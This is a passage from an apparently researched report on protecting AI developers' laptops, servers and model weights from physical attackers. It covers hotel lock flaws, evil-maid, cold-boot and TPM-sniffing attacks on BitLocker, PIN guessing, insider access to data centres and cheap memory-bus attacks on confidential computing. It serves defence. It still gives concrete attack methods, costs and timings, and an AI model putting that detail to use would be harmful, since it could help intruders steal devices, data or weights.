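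Tuominen and Hirvonen told Assa Abloy about the vulnerability in April 2017, and the company had a software update ready about a year later. Hotels had to install it on each lock individually. Estimates of how many locks and hotels were affected vary widely. F-Secure wrote of millions of locks in tens of thousands of hotels. *Security Vulnerabilities in VingCard Electronic Locks* (Schneier, 2018) quotes a WIRED report in which the researchers estimated 140,000 hotels and Assa Abloy estimated 500,000 to a million locks. Those last two figures can hardly both be right, since a million locks in 140,000 hotels would be about seven per hotel.

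Repairs are best documented for Saflok, a line of locks made by the Swiss company dormakaba. Wouters, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Unsaflok*, reported flaws in more than three million locks at over 13,000 properties in 131 countries. They told dormakaba in September 2022, and the first hotels received upgrades in November 2023. By March 2024, when the researchers disclosed the flaws publicly, about 36 percent of the locks had been fixed, leaving more than 1.9 million open to attack.

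The delay arose partly because the locks are not connected to the internet, so a technician has to go from door to door, as RFID Journal's *Hackers Show Vulnerabilities of RFID-Based Hotel Door Locks* explains. Some older locks also need new hardware, and the hotel has to reissue every keycard and upgrade its front-desk software, and perhaps its lifts, car park and payment systems. In February 2026 dormakaba's notice to customers, *Saflok systems (System 6000™, Ambiance™, and Community™)*, still urged them to upgrade "as soon as possible" and gave no figure for completed repairs.

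Replacing the cards may not make the locks secure either. Some upgraded Saflok hotels use a card type called MIFARE Ultralight C. *BREAKMEIFYOUCAN!* (Nye, Teuwen and colleagues, 2026) showed that in certain real-world set-ups an attacker could weaken its encryption enough to find the key with modest computing power. The paper also reported weaknesses in a newer type, Ultralight AES. Vingcard, the Assa Abloy brand behind the Vision locks, replied in *Academic Research Publication Referencing MIFARE Ultralight AES* (2026) that its customers with AES cards were safe because any one of three precautions it uses would prevent the attack. A hotel's safety therefore depends on how its installer set up the system, which a guest cannot check. Lesser-known brands have problems too. CERT Polska's *CVE-2025-4053* (2025), a notice from Poland's computer emergency team, warned that an attacker could turn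 a guest card for Be-Tech locks into a master key for the whole building. Fixing this flaw requires replacing the software, the cards and the locks' circuit boards.

Neither the F-Secure researchers nor the Unsaflok team knew of anyone using their methods in a real attack. However, Wouters and colleagues warn that a lock's entry records may attribute a break-in to the wrong card or staff member, so a hotel could check its records and still miss one. The ACLU describes an American company, LSI, that taught police, intelligence and military staff to get past hotel locks. According to the WIRED report, LSI's advertised courses covered Vingcard products.

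An attacker needs none of this expertise if the hotel cooperates. Cleaners, maintenance workers and managers have keys that open many rooms, and the use of a cleaner's card on a weekday morning looks normal in the records. An attacker can bribe one employee, and a security service can instruct the manager. Hotels also need a way to open room safes when guests forget their codes. A safe discourages casual theft, so it is useful for a passport, but it does little to protect a laptop that a government wants to copy. A door chain can keep out someone with a forged or borrowed card, but only while the guest is in the room.

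### What the known cases establish

RAND cites news reports that someone was believed to have copied the laptop of Carlos Gutierrez, then US Commerce Secretary, during an official trip to China in late 2007. This case comes closest to the classic hotel-room story, but it is also one of the least certain, because it rests on a suspicion reported by journalists rather than a finding by a court or a published investigation. The suspicion is plausible, since a cabinet member's laptop would be an obvious target and the host government would have had ample opportunity to copy it.

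Officials' access is less in doubt in the case of Sidd Bikkannavar, an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 2017, American border officers detained him on his return from Chile and pressured him until he let them search his NASA-issued phone. The case shows that an employer's ownership of a device may not keep border officers out of it, even when the employer is part of the same government. It doesn't establish that the officers copied anything or wanted NASA's secrets.

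An official of the Palestinian organisation Hamas was killed in a Dubai hotel room in 2010, and many people believe that the Israeli intelligence agency Mossad was responsible. According to the report that Schneier quotes, the killers seem to have got into the room by reprogramming its Vingcard lock. A state-level team could presumably use the same method to enter an empty room and copy a laptop's drive.

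Ordinary thefts have left much firmer evidence. In September 2012, someone stole a laptop from a guest's room at a Hyatt in Houston (Fox News, *Hotels scramble for security solutions after hackers compromise room locks*). The hotel's management confirmed in a letter that the intruder had used a digital tool on the lock (Skift, 2012). Police arrested a suspect and charged him with theft. RAND also mentions a laptop stolen from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The laptop held personal records on 17.5 million veterans and serving members of the military, though the thief may not have known this.

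None of these people worked for an AI developer, and public reports of hotel-room or border attacks on AI staff are hard to find. The scarcity of reports is weak evidence of how common covert copying is, because victims rarely notice it.

### What travellers and their employers can do

The most useful precaution is to keep little on the device. Many organisations lend travelling staff a clean laptop with only the files they need for the trip, which limits the damage from theft, copying or inspection. A loan phone matters just as much, because an employee's usual phone may hold work messages and the app that approves logins. But travellers still have to work, and once they sign in to their normal accounts, the clean laptop gives access to most of what their usual one did. A temporary account with narrow permissions, which the company closes when the traveller returns, is therefore as important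 as the loaned devices.

Travellers can also keep credentials off the laptop by signing out of company systems after each session and not saving passwords on it. They can carry their hardware security key separately, so that a thief who takes the laptop bag doesn't also get the key. These steps protect accounts from someone who copies the drive. They help much less against tampering, because an altered laptop can capture a password as the owner types it or take over a session once the owner has signed in.

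F-Secure's Hirvonen advised guests not to leave valuables in the room. Carrying a laptop everywhere defeats most hotel-room attacks and costs nothing, and it is easier with a small, light laptop. Few people manage it for a whole week, because they go swimming, attend formal dinners and visit buildings that ban electronics. A patient attacker needs only one such absence. Colleagues who travel together can look after each other's devices. Travellers cannot choose to keep hold of their laptops at a border.

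Tamper-evident seals, such as stickers that tear or patterns that are hard to reproduce, can reveal that someone has opened the laptop's case. The owner has to photograph the seal beforehand and compare it carefully afterwards. A seal over the screws won't reveal an attacker who uses a port or signs in with a stolen password, and a well-equipped intelligence service may be able to replace the seal. Seals also wear out in luggage. The company should decide before the trip how to treat a damaged seal, because a traveller in a hurry will be tempted to blame rough handling.

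When the traveller returns, the company should keep the laptop off the internal network until staff have inspected or wiped it. Wiping the drive removes ordinary malware but may leave altered firmware in place, a problem SRLabs also described with infected USB devices. An inspection can find known kinds of tampering but can't prove there was none. After a high-risk trip, it may be safer to retire the laptop or keep it only for travel. The company should also change any credentials used on the trip, because an attacker who copied them could still use them after the laptop is wiped.

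RAND's SL2 includes reporting lost and stolen devices. It would make sense to extend that rule to any device that officials took out of an employee's sight, and to make clear that nobody will get into trouble for unlocking a phone at a border. An employee who expects blame may keep quiet, and the company would then lose its one advantage in such cases, which is knowing that the device was out of the employee's sight.

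Loan laptops do not help at home, where staff use their normal equipment every day. RAND calls for strict remote-work policies at SL2, and at SL4 it suggests devices with limited interfaces, such as Chromebooks, which are laptops built mainly for using online services. A laptop that serves mostly as a screen and keyboard for company servers has less on it to copy. The company can also refuse the most sensitive kinds of access to anyone outside the office, so that a visitor who tampers with a laptop at an employee's home gains less access.

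A company can also limit travel itself. In their July 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include restrictions on researchers' travel and communication among the measures for their two highest levels of protection for insights, and they expect measures at those levels to change how organisations operate. Such restrictions protect what a researcher knows as well as what is on the laptop, since a recruiter or a friendly stranger can ask questions over dinner even if the researcher brought an empty loan laptop. But they also cut researchers off from conferences and collaborators, and some of the people a company most wants to keep might leave for an employer that lets them travel.

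## What disk encryption protects, and what gets past it

Full-disk encryption is the usual defence against an intruder who gets into a hotel room and tries to read the data on a laptop. It scrambles everything on the drive so that nobody can read it without a key. It works very well against thieves, but much less well against someone who handles the laptop and then lets its owner use it again. The default settings on many Windows machines make this second kind of attack easier.

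### How a laptop gets its key

Encryption software uses a data key, a long random number, to scramble data on its way to the drive and unscramble it on the way back. A 128-bit key, a common length, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tried a trillion every second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. Attackers therefore look for the key rather than try to break the encryption.

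BitLocker, the encryption system in Windows, keeps the data key on the drive in encrypted form. Pulse Security's *Extracting BitLocker keys from a TPM* explains that a master key encrypts the data key, and several "protectors" each encrypt a copy of the master key. The two default protectors are a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) and a recovery key for emergencies. These layers let an owner change a PIN without re-encrypting the whole drive. Anyone who obtains the recovery key can open the drive, so a company has to guard its list of recovery keys as carefully as its laptops.

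When someone switches the laptop on, the key reaches memory in four steps.

1. The laptop's built-in firmware checks the start-up software and gives the TPM a digital fingerprint of it.
2. If the fingerprint matches the expected one, the TPM releases the master key to the processor. Where the company requires a start-up PIN, the TPM needs the correct PIN as well.
3. The processor reads the encrypted data key from the drive and decrypts it with the master key.
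4. The data key stays in memory while the laptop is on, because the processor needs it whenever it reads or writes a file.

According to the security firm Compass Security, Windows 11 uses BitLocker's "TPM-only" mode by default. In that mode, the laptop unlocks its drive without any input from the owner when anyone presses the power button, and only the Windows login screen keeps that person from the files. Apple's FileVault ties the key to the user's login password, and many Linux laptops require a passphrase at start-up, so both are closer to BitLocker with a PIN.

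| State of the laptop | Where the data key is | What an intruder can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Powered off | On the drive, in encrypted form | Scrambled data, and the small unencrypted part of the drive that starts the laptop. In TPM-only mode the intruder can also switch the laptop on, which puts it in the locked state |
| Asleep | In memory | The memory chips, any port that gives access to memory, and the login screen |
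| Locked | In memory | The same, plus whatever running programs and network connections expose |
| Unlocked | In memory | Every file and open account that the owner can use |

Closing a laptop's lid usually puts it to sleep, so a traveller who closes it and goes to dinner leaves the encryption key in memory. Windows Forum's *BitLocker TPM Bus Sniffing* (2026) recommends shutting down or hibernating for this reason. Hibernation writes the contents of memory to a file on the drive and cuts the power. It is as safe as shutting down if the file is stored on the encrypted part of the drive, as Microsoft's *Locking up Your BitLocker* advises.

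Disk encryption works best against a thief who steals a powered-off laptop and doesn't know the PIN or password. Even TPM-only mode protects a drive removed from the laptop, because the chip that releases the key is still in the laptop. Encryption also protects lost storage. RAND mentions a Heathrow Airport employee who dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street in 2017. It held details of security patrols, camera locations and plans for protecting the Queen. Encryption would have prevented whoever found the stick from reading them.

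Disk encryption protects against someone who steals a computer and then tries to get at the data, but not against someone who has access to the computer over a period of time. The security writer Bruce Schneier made this point in a 2009 comment quoted in Slashdot's *Of Encrypted Hard Drives and "Evil Maids"*.

### Filming the password

An intruder can hide a camera in a hotel room or a home, film the owner typing the password, and use that password to decrypt a copy of the drive, however strong the encryption is. RAND lists this as one of two ways to overcome drive encryption when a device is away from the office, but cites no case. The intruder needs a clear view of the keyboard, a copy of the drive and a way to retrieve the footage.

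If the password alone unlocks the drive, an intruder who has copied the drive and filmed the owner typing the password can decrypt the copy anywhere. Requiring the laptop's TPM as well makes this harder, because the copy can't be decrypted without the original machine, even with the right PIN. The intruder has to come back, start the laptop and type the PIN.

Travellers can cover their hands or work with their back to a wall, but few will do it every time. Microsoft's *BitLocker countermeasures* describes a more reliable defence, in which a company puts part of the key on a USB stick so that the laptop starts only with the TPM, the PIN and the stick together. A camera can't film the contents of the stick. But the traveller has to carry it, and people who find this tiresome will leave it in the laptop.

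### Changing the software that asks for the password

Some start-up software has to stay unencrypted because it runs before the key is available. In an evil-maid attack, the intruder alters that software so that it records the password. Joanna Rutkowska, a security researcher, released a working demonstration against TrueCrypt, then a popular encryption program, on the blog The Invisible Things (2009). The intruder started the laptop from a prepared USB stick, waited a minute or two and left. After the owner had typed the password, the intruder could return, read the recorded password and take the laptop.

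Shutting the laptop down didn't help, since the attack began with a powered-off machine. A firmware password that prevented starting from USB only delayed the intruder, who could take the drive out, alter it in another computer and put it back. Rutkowska estimated that this would add 5 to 15 minutes at most. Two-factor login was not enough on its own, because the altered software could record the final key after the login was complete.

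A TrueCrypt developer told Rutkowska that the program was not designed to stop such "janitor" attacks. The developer argued that the owner has to stop using hardware for sensitive data once an attacker has worked on it, and that a good strongbox would show whether anyone had got in. Rutkowska asked why anyone with an impenetrable strongbox would need encryption. The developer had a point, because no program can guarantee the safety of a machine that someone may have rebuilt. But an owner who can't tell that someone has tampered with a laptop will keep using it, and Rutkowska's method needed only a USB stick and a couple of minutes.

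Verified boot makes the attack much harder. The firmware runs only start-up software with an approved digital signature (Secure Boot, on Windows machines), and the TPM withholds the master key if the software's fingerprint has changed. An intruder who gets altered software to run can still use it to show a fake PIN prompt, record what the owner types and display a wrong-PIN message. The software then deletes itself and restarts the laptop, so the only sign is that a correct PIN failed once. Rutkowska advised an owner who was confident of having typed it correctly to destroy the laptop. Most people would assume they had mistyped, so a company that relies on verified boot should tell travelling staff to report an unexpected PIN failure.

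Verified boot also doesn't detect a recording device between the keyboard and the rest of the machine. A second factor helps there, because the recorded keystrokes alone are then not enough to unlock the disk. Rutkowska thought that very few organisations could replace the memory or processor with a malicious part.

### Reading keys from memory

Memory chips store data as electric charge, which the computer has to refresh constantly. Halderman, Schoen and colleagues showed in *Lest We Remember* (2008) that the charge lasts for several seconds after the power goes, even at room temperature and even if someone removes the chips. In the machines they tested, the data took between about 2.5 and 35 seconds to disappear completely. When they cooled chips to around −50 °C with an upturned can of compressed air, less than 1 percent of the data had decayed after ten minutes without power.

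That is long enough for a cold-boot attack. The intruder cuts the power and copies the memory, either by restarting the laptop with a small program or by moving the chips to another computer, then searches the copy for keys. The team recovered keys for BitLocker, FileVault and Linux's dm-crypt. *Lest we remember* discusses several partial defences but identifies "no simple remedy".

A laptop that has been off for several minutes at room temperature has no key left in its memory. In TPM-only mode, however, an intruder can switch the laptop on, let the TPM release the key and then carry out the attack. Protection therefore requires both shutting the laptop down, which removes the key from memory, and a start-up PIN, which stops the key from being loaded again when an intruder switches the laptop on. Many newer laptops have memory soldered to the main board, so an intruder cannot move the chips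 but can still restart the machine with another program.

An attacker can also get the same keys through some fast ports, without cutting the power. Thunderbolt and the older FireWire let an attached device read the computer's memory directly, which speeds up external drives and displays. In 2020 Björn Ruytenberg, of Eindhoven University of Technology, described a set of flaws called Thunderspy. With about five minutes, a screwdriver and portable equipment, an intruder could switch off a laptop's Thunderbolt protections and read data from a machine that was locked or asleep. Software updates could not fix the flaws in the affected controllers. Many laptops made since 2019 restrict which parts of memory a Thunderbolt device can reach, which prevents much of the attack. On older laptops, a company can block Thunderbolt devices or disable the port.

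In *Locking up Your BitLocker*, Microsoft considers TPM-only mode suitable for tablets and for laptops without such ports. It recommends a start-up PIN for laptops that have them and for any device that needs high security. An AI researcher's laptop would normally meet both conditions.

### Catching the key between two chips

Some laptops have a separate TPM on the main board, and others have one built into the processor. A separate TPM sends BitLocker's master key to the processor along physical wires. SCRT's *Privilege escalation through TPM Sniffing when BitLocker PIN is enabled* (2024) identifies two weaknesses in this connection, which is slow and carries the key unencrypted. An intruder can open the laptop, attach probes, switch it on and record the key.

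Wavestone's *BitLocker Overview* (2026) lists three conditions for the attack: €140 of probes and recording equipment, physical access to a powered-off laptop, and no start-up PIN. Microsoft has maintained that the attack requires skill and lengthy access. However, *Beating Bitlocker In 43 Seconds* (Fabio, 2024) reports that a researcher known as Stacksmashing got the key in 43 seconds with less than $10 of hardware. A first attempt in a dark hotel room would take longer than a prepared demonstration on a familiar machine, but even ten times as long would be little more than seven minutes.

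A TPM built into the processor has no exposed wires to probe. A start-up PIN protects a separate TPM, because the chip doesn't release the key until someone enters the PIN. However, SCRT's work concerned laptops with a PIN. Someone who knows the PIN, such as an intruder who has filmed it being typed or the employee who normally uses the laptop, can capture the key and use it to gain administrator rights that the company never granted.

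### The BitLocker flaws of 2025 and 2026

Intruders have had several ways into laptops in TPM-only mode without opening the case. One group of flaws involves the Windows recovery environment, a small repair system that can unlock the encrypted drive automatically. In 2025, Microsoft described one such attack, BitUnlocker, in which the start-up software could check one copy of the repair system and then load another that the intruder controlled. Microsoft released a fix in July of that year.

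heise's *Attack bypasses BitLocker using Windows Recovery Environment* reports that researchers at the security firm Intrinsec could undo the correction on some computers by putting back the old, faulty start-up software. Secure Boot still accepts that software because it checks the certificate behind a signature but not the software's version. The attack takes minutes and needs a USB stick. heise expected the problem to end when the old certificates expired in October 2026. Relying on that is risky, because a laptop that still trusts an expired certificate may go on accepting software signed before the expiry date. Moving to the new certificate and revoking the old one is safer but cumbersome, and few organisations have completed the process.

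More flaws became public in 2026. Elcomsoft's *A Decade of BitLocker Vulnerabilities* describes one, published in May, in which code dating from 2005 leaks keys from memory during start-up. The same month, a researcher using the name Nightmare-Eclipse released YellowKey, which opened drives with the default Windows 11 settings within seconds, according to Ars Technica's *Zero-day exploit completely defeats default Windows 11 BitLocker protections* (2026). Microsoft fixed it in June, according to *Windows 11's June Patch Tuesday closes an intentional BitLocker backdoor* (Okemwa, 2026), though the word "intentional" is an unproven accusation. *Nightmare-Eclipse Drops Another BitLocker Bypass After YellowKey Patch* (Harper, 2026) reports that the same researcher published another bypass within days of the fix.

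In July Microsoft disclosed CVE-2026-50661, another flaw that exposed the drive to anyone with physical access to the laptop. Cyber Security News' *Windows BitLocker 0‑Day Vulnerability Allows Hackers to Bypass Security Feature* (2026) reports that Microsoft knew of no attacks using it at the time. Microsoft has fixed this one, according to The CyberSec Guru's *Windows BitLocker Zero-Day Allows Physical Bypass of Disk Encryption (CVE-2026-50661)*.

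FastUnlock, which became public in November 2026, lets someone run programs on a locked Windows laptop without signing in. It uses only software that comes with Windows, according to TechSpot's *A new Windows zero-day reportedly gets past BitLocker* (2026). Johnson reproduced it in a security firm's laboratory and published ways to detect it (*FastUnlock*, 2026). Microsoft had not released a fix by 22 November, and nobody had reported an attack, according to KBY Technologies' *Windows FastUnlock Lock-Screen Bypass* (2026).

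Prompt updates are necessary, but they leave a laptop exposed whenever someone publishes a flaw before the fix is ready. A start-up PIN removes much of that exposure. The Intrinsec researchers recommend one because it prevents most BitLocker attacks, and Elcomsoft says it also defeats the memory leak. On a powered-off laptop, the PIN also keeps an intruder from reaching the lock screen that FastUnlock attacks, but it doesn't protect a laptop that is already on and locked.

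### Guessing the PIN

A six-digit PIN has only a million possible values, so its strength depends on the TPM limiting the number of guesses. According to Microsoft's documentation, the TPM allows 32 wrong attempts, then one more every ten minutes. At that rate, trying every six-digit PIN would take 19 years.

Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026), in *Hello Again*, reduced the 19 years to 20 days. A built-in TPM has no permanent memory, so it stores its records, including the count of wrong guesses, on a separate flash chip on the main board. The records are encrypted, so an intruder can't edit them but may be able to save an old copy and put it back. Newer flash chips contain a counter that should expose old copies, but the team found faults in the way AMD processors use this counter and in flash chips made by Winbond, one of the largest suppliers.

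On an Intel laptop with a Winbond chip, the team made 32 guesses, restarted the machine with the old count of failed guesses, and repeated the process. After some tuning, they reached 34.1 guesses a minute. At that rate, trying all one million six-digit PINs would take about 20 days, and finding the right one would take half that on average. An eight-digit PIN would take up to six years. Microsoft also allows "enhanced" PINs with letters, and a random mix of eight lower-case letters and digits could take more than 150,000 years to guess at the same rate.

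This attack involves removing a chip from the main board and keeping the machine for days, so it suits someone who has stolen a laptop better than someone who has borrowed it for an evening. By then the company should have cancelled the laptop's credentials, but any research notes or code on the drive would still be useful to the thief. A long PIN therefore matters most for laptops that hold algorithmic insights.

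The same method works against Windows Hello, the PIN that many people use at the login screen. Werling and colleagues calculated that it would find a four-digit Hello PIN within 40 hours, instead of 69 days. In TPM-only mode, that PIN may be all that protects the files on a stolen laptop, and it can also open company accounts. Microsoft counts the business version of Hello as two-factor authentication, but the factors are the laptop and the PIN, so a thief who has the laptop and works out the PIN has both. A hardware login key on the owner's key ring is a better second factor, if the company's systems require it.

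The researchers told the manufacturers, but none had committed to fixing the underlying faults when the paper appeared. Microsoft said it would raise its recommended minimum length for Hello PINs to six digits. AMD, which should be able to fix its part with a firmware update, has since issued a security bulletin, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Windows BitLocker加密被破！原本破解要19年：如今只需20天* (2026). In idw's *Windows-Sicherheit* (2026), the team's university recommends longer PINs, which owners can set without waiting for a fix.

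Both types of TPM have a weakness that a long start-up PIN makes up for. A separate chip keeps its own count of wrong guesses but sends the key over exposed wires, while a built-in TPM hides the key but may lose the count.

| Way past the encryption | Full shutdown | Start-up PIN | Verified boot | Built-in TPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filmed password | No effect | No effect, since the camera films the PIN too | No effect | Makes a copied drive useless without the laptop, as a separate TPM also does |
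| Altered start-up software | No effect | No effect alone | Withholds the key, but a fake prompt may catch the PIN | No added effect |
| Keys read from memory | Works only with a PIN | Works only if the laptop is off | Little effect | No effect |
| Key caught between chips | No effect | Stops it unless the intruder knows the PIN | No effect | Stops it |
| Flaws in Windows start-up or recovery | No effect alone | Stops most known ones if the laptop is off | Old signed software may pass | No effect |
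| Guessing the PIN | No effect | Depends on its length | No effect | May let the intruder reset the count |

The table omits hardware login keys because they protect online accounts, not the drive. They limit what an intruder can do after getting into it.

### Two ten-minute visits

Suppose a researcher leaves a laptop in a hotel room during dinner on Monday and again on Tuesday, and works on it in between. An intruder has ten minutes in the room each evening, and brings a hidden camera and tools they have practiced using.

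If the researcher has only closed the lid and the laptop is in TPM-only mode, access on Monday may be enough to unlock the drive. The encryption key is still in memory. If the laptop has a separate TPM chip, the intruder can also restart the laptop and record the key as it passes from the chip to the processor. If the laptop lacks recent updates, the intruder may be able to use a published flaw to unlock the drive without opening the case.

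Now suppose the laptop is fully updated, has a built-in TPM and is shut down, but is still in TPM-only mode. The intruder switches it on and reaches the login screen. Unless FastUnlock or some unpublished flaw works, the intruder gets little on Monday, and so hides the camera and leaves. On Tuesday morning the camera records the researcher typing the login PIN. That evening the intruder logs in with the PIN and copies data to an external drive, which could take up to 300 gigabytes in ten minutes if it writes 500 megabytes a second.

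With an eight-digit start-up PIN, the intruder is very unlikely to unlock the disk on Monday. Even with the guessing equipment already attached, ten minutes would allow only about 341 guesses out of 100 million possible PINs. Verified boot stops altered start-up software from obtaining the key. Neither setting stops the camera, which now films two PINs instead of one, and the intruder types both on Tuesday.

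If the laptop also needs a USB stick to start and the researcher takes the stick to dinner, an intruder who has filmed the PINs still can't open the drive. If the researcher also carries a hardware login key, the intruder can't use the PINs to sign in to the company's systems from another computer. The combination that works is a full shutdown, a long start-up PIN, verified boot, current updates and a USB stick that the researcher keeps with them. An intelligence service could still put a recording device or a malicious part inside the case, though ten minutes is not long for that and a seal over the screws might show it.

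### When the owner logs in

An intruder who has altered the laptop may not need the key. Once the owner has logged in, the laptop decrypts any file that a program running under the owner's account opens. RAND points out that an attacker with physical access can install software that extracts any information a legitimate user opens, and concludes that encryption alone can't keep such an attacker from sensitive data. For the same reason, encryption doesn't hinder a keystroke injector.

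Disk encryption protects data at rest, when nobody is using it. It doesn't stop an attacker who waits for the owner to start work, because data in use has to be readable. A longer key or a stronger PIN doesn't help against this attack, since the owner supplies the PIN and the laptop decrypts the data. Model weights on a server are exposed in the same way, because the chips that run the model can't calculate with scrambled numbers.

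## Physical access to servers, and the limits of encrypted memory

The servers that run a model stay in one building, unlike a travelling engineer's laptop, but many people who have never met the research team can walk up to the machines.

### Who can touch the machines

Something is nearly always broken in a cluster of thousands of chips, so data-centre technicians open servers every day to replace drives, memory modules, cables and accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of a model's arithmetic. If the AI company rents its computing from a cloud provider, those technicians work for the provider. Under a colocation contract, the company owns the servers but rents space, power and cooling, and the landlord's staff have keys to the building. Manufacturers also send contractors to repair equipment they made. Cleaners, electricians and cooling engineers have no reason to touch a server,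 but RAND points out that access to the room is enough for an attack, whatever the reason for the visit. Intruders can also talk their way in by claiming to have left something inside.

Most of these people cannot log in to the servers, but they can remove a drive, plug something into a port or add a component inside the case. When a technician does this, it looks like routine work. An attacker might pay a technician, pose as one, or set up the firm that employs one. RAND cites a Yahoo News report about Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. According to that report, the operation involved several front companies, set up to get a single mechanic with a USB device into the plant at Natanz.

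The attempted robbery of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London in 2004 also began with people inside the building. RAND describes the intruders as attackers posing as overnight janitors, but the detective who led the investigation told The Register (2009) that the bank's security supervisor, Kevin O'Donoghue, had repeatedly let two hackers into the office. The detective also said someone had turned down the sensitivity of the cameras so they did not record the trading floor.

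The hackers installed a keylogger, a program that records what people type. iTnews' *Foiling a thoroughly modern bank heist* reports that it also took screenshots and saved everything in a file on the same computer. The bank's antivirus software missed it, and so did the network defences, because it sent nothing through the firewall. The intruders came back three or four weeks later to collect the passwords, although the jury heard that it was a matter of days, according to Finextra's *Hackers accused of £229m Sumitomo fraud plot*. They then sat in the bank over a weekend and tried to send £229 million to 20 accounts in 10 countries. The transfers failed, and O'Donoghue went to prison for four years, as Finextra's *Two found guilty in £229 million Sumitomo spyware fraud case* reports.

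The two accounts imply different defences. To stop a supervisor who controlled both the doors and the visitors, a company would have needed someone outside the guard team to review camera settings and weekend entries. Vetting cleaners more carefully would not have stopped that supervisor. The case also shows that network monitoring cannot detect stolen data that an intruder collects in person.

### Discarded drives

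Equipment that leaves the building may be easier to reach than equipment inside it. If a company throws away storage devices without wiping or shredding them, RAND considers this an easy, low-risk opportunity for an attacker.

In September 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced that Morgan Stanley's wealth-management business would pay $35 million over its handling of customer data, including data on retired equipment. According to the regulator, the firm had hired a moving company with no experience of destroying data to dispose of thousands of drives and servers. The movers sold many of them, and some reached an internet auction site with customers' data still readable. Morgan Stanley recovered a few of the devices, which held thousands of pieces of unencrypted data, but never found the vast majority. It also lost track of 42 servers from local offices. Such servers could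 encrypt their contents, but the firm had failed for years to switch the feature on. Morgan Stanley settled without admitting or denying the findings.

An AI server's drives may hold checkpoints or a local copy of the weights. Drives are the main worry when a company sells a server or returns a faulty part under warranty, because memory loses its contents soon after the power is cut (cold-boot attacks exploit the short delay). If the drives are encrypted and the keys are stored elsewhere, the company can make the data unreadable by destroying the keys, even on a broken drive that no longer responds to a wipe command.

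### Why the weights have to be readable

Encryption can't protect a model's weights while they are in use, just as it can't protect files on an unlocked laptop. To produce each word of an answer, an accelerator multiplies numbers that represent the text by the model's weights, billions of times. If an input is 2 and a weight is 3, the chip must get 6. Ordinary encryption turns the 3 into an unrelated number, which gives the wrong product. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for a large model. The server therefore decrypts the weights first, and anyone who can read its memory at that point can copy them.

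Confidential computing reduces this exposure. The processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips and decrypts it only when it returns, inside an isolated area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). The design is meant to keep out even the server's operating system and administrators. Intel's SGX protects part of a single program this way, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one).

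Encrypted memory is little use to a developer who cannot tell whether a distant server has it switched on. Remote attestation lets the developer check by "cryptographically verifying claims about hardware and software", as NVIDIA puts it. For model weights, it would work roughly as follows.

1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key on its own key server.
2. The processor in the data centre starts a protected virtual machine and takes a digital fingerprint of the software in it.
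3. The processor signs a report containing the fingerprint. It uses an attestation key, which the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The accelerator produces a signed report of its own.
4. The key server checks the signatures and fingerprints. If they match what the developer expects, it sends the key for the weights to the virtual machine.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them over an encrypted link to the accelerator, which decrypts them again and starts work.

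Everything after the third step depends on the attestation key staying secret. Anyone with a copy can sign a report for a machine that has no protection.

### How far the technology had come by 2026

The experts RAND interviewed agreed overwhelmingly in 2024 that confidential computing was the "strategic next step" for protecting weights. RAND considered it feasible in the near term but "not production-ready", and included it in SL4 with the note "when available".

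Two years later, large cloud providers and chipmakers sell confidential computing. Gekker and colleagues reported in July 2026 that Microsoft and OpenAI were working to bring it to production inference on Azure, as were Amazon and Anthropic on AWS. They rank it fourth among priorities for AI security, but still describe the gap between demonstrations and production systems as "substantial". The industry has no common format for attestation, so each company must build its own checks for each type of chip. Monitoring and incident response are harder because the security team cannot see inside the protected area either. Most of the work also concerns inference, although training clusters hold checkpoints and unpublished methods that are just as sensitive.

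Confidential computing came to accelerators later than to ordinary processors. NVIDIA introduced it with its Hopper chips, according to Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, and its release notes now cover the newer Blackwell generation. One of the modes listed there gives each virtual machine a single accelerator. A one-terabyte model, however, would need at least 13 Hopper H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the protection would have to cover the links between them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's system, calls it a major step forward. The study also found that the system encrypted the contents of certain messages between processor and accelerator but left information about the message queue readable, and that NVIDIA's proprietary components make outside analysis difficult.

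### Three cheap attacks on encrypted memory

An interposer is a small circuit board that sits between a processor and a memory module and can observe or alter the signals between them. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker could learn a good deal about a protected program just from the memory addresses it used. Estimates put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Three studies in the autumn of 2025 undermined the argument, often made by companies that relied on trusted execution environments (TEEs), that only a well-funded laboratory could carry out such an attack.

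| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection attacked | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Type of memory | DDR4 (older) | DDR4 | DDR5 (current) |
| Reported cost | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| What it exposed | Contents of SGX memory; AMD's attestation | An SGX attestation key | Intel attestation keys; signing keys in an AMD virtual machine |
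| AI accelerators | Not attacked | Not attacked | Chips not broken, but their attestation misused |

Jesse De Meulemeester, David Oswald, Ingrid Verbauwhede and Jo Van Bulck, of KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, developed Battering RAM. The same group had earlier used $10 of equipment to make two memory addresses lead to the same place, and the chipmakers had responded with checks at start-up. The Battering RAM board behaves normally during those checks. Afterwards, it redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls, as SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device* explains. This let the team read and change any SGX-protected memory on the Intel machines, and it broke attestation on AMD machines even with every update installed.

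WireTap, by Alex Seto, Oytun Kuday Duran, Samy Amer and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, observes data without altering it. It exploits the deterministic memory encryption in Intel's servers, where the same value stored at the same address always has the same encrypted form. An attacker who sees enough encrypted versions of known values can compile a dictionary and look up the rest. The team extracted a server's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

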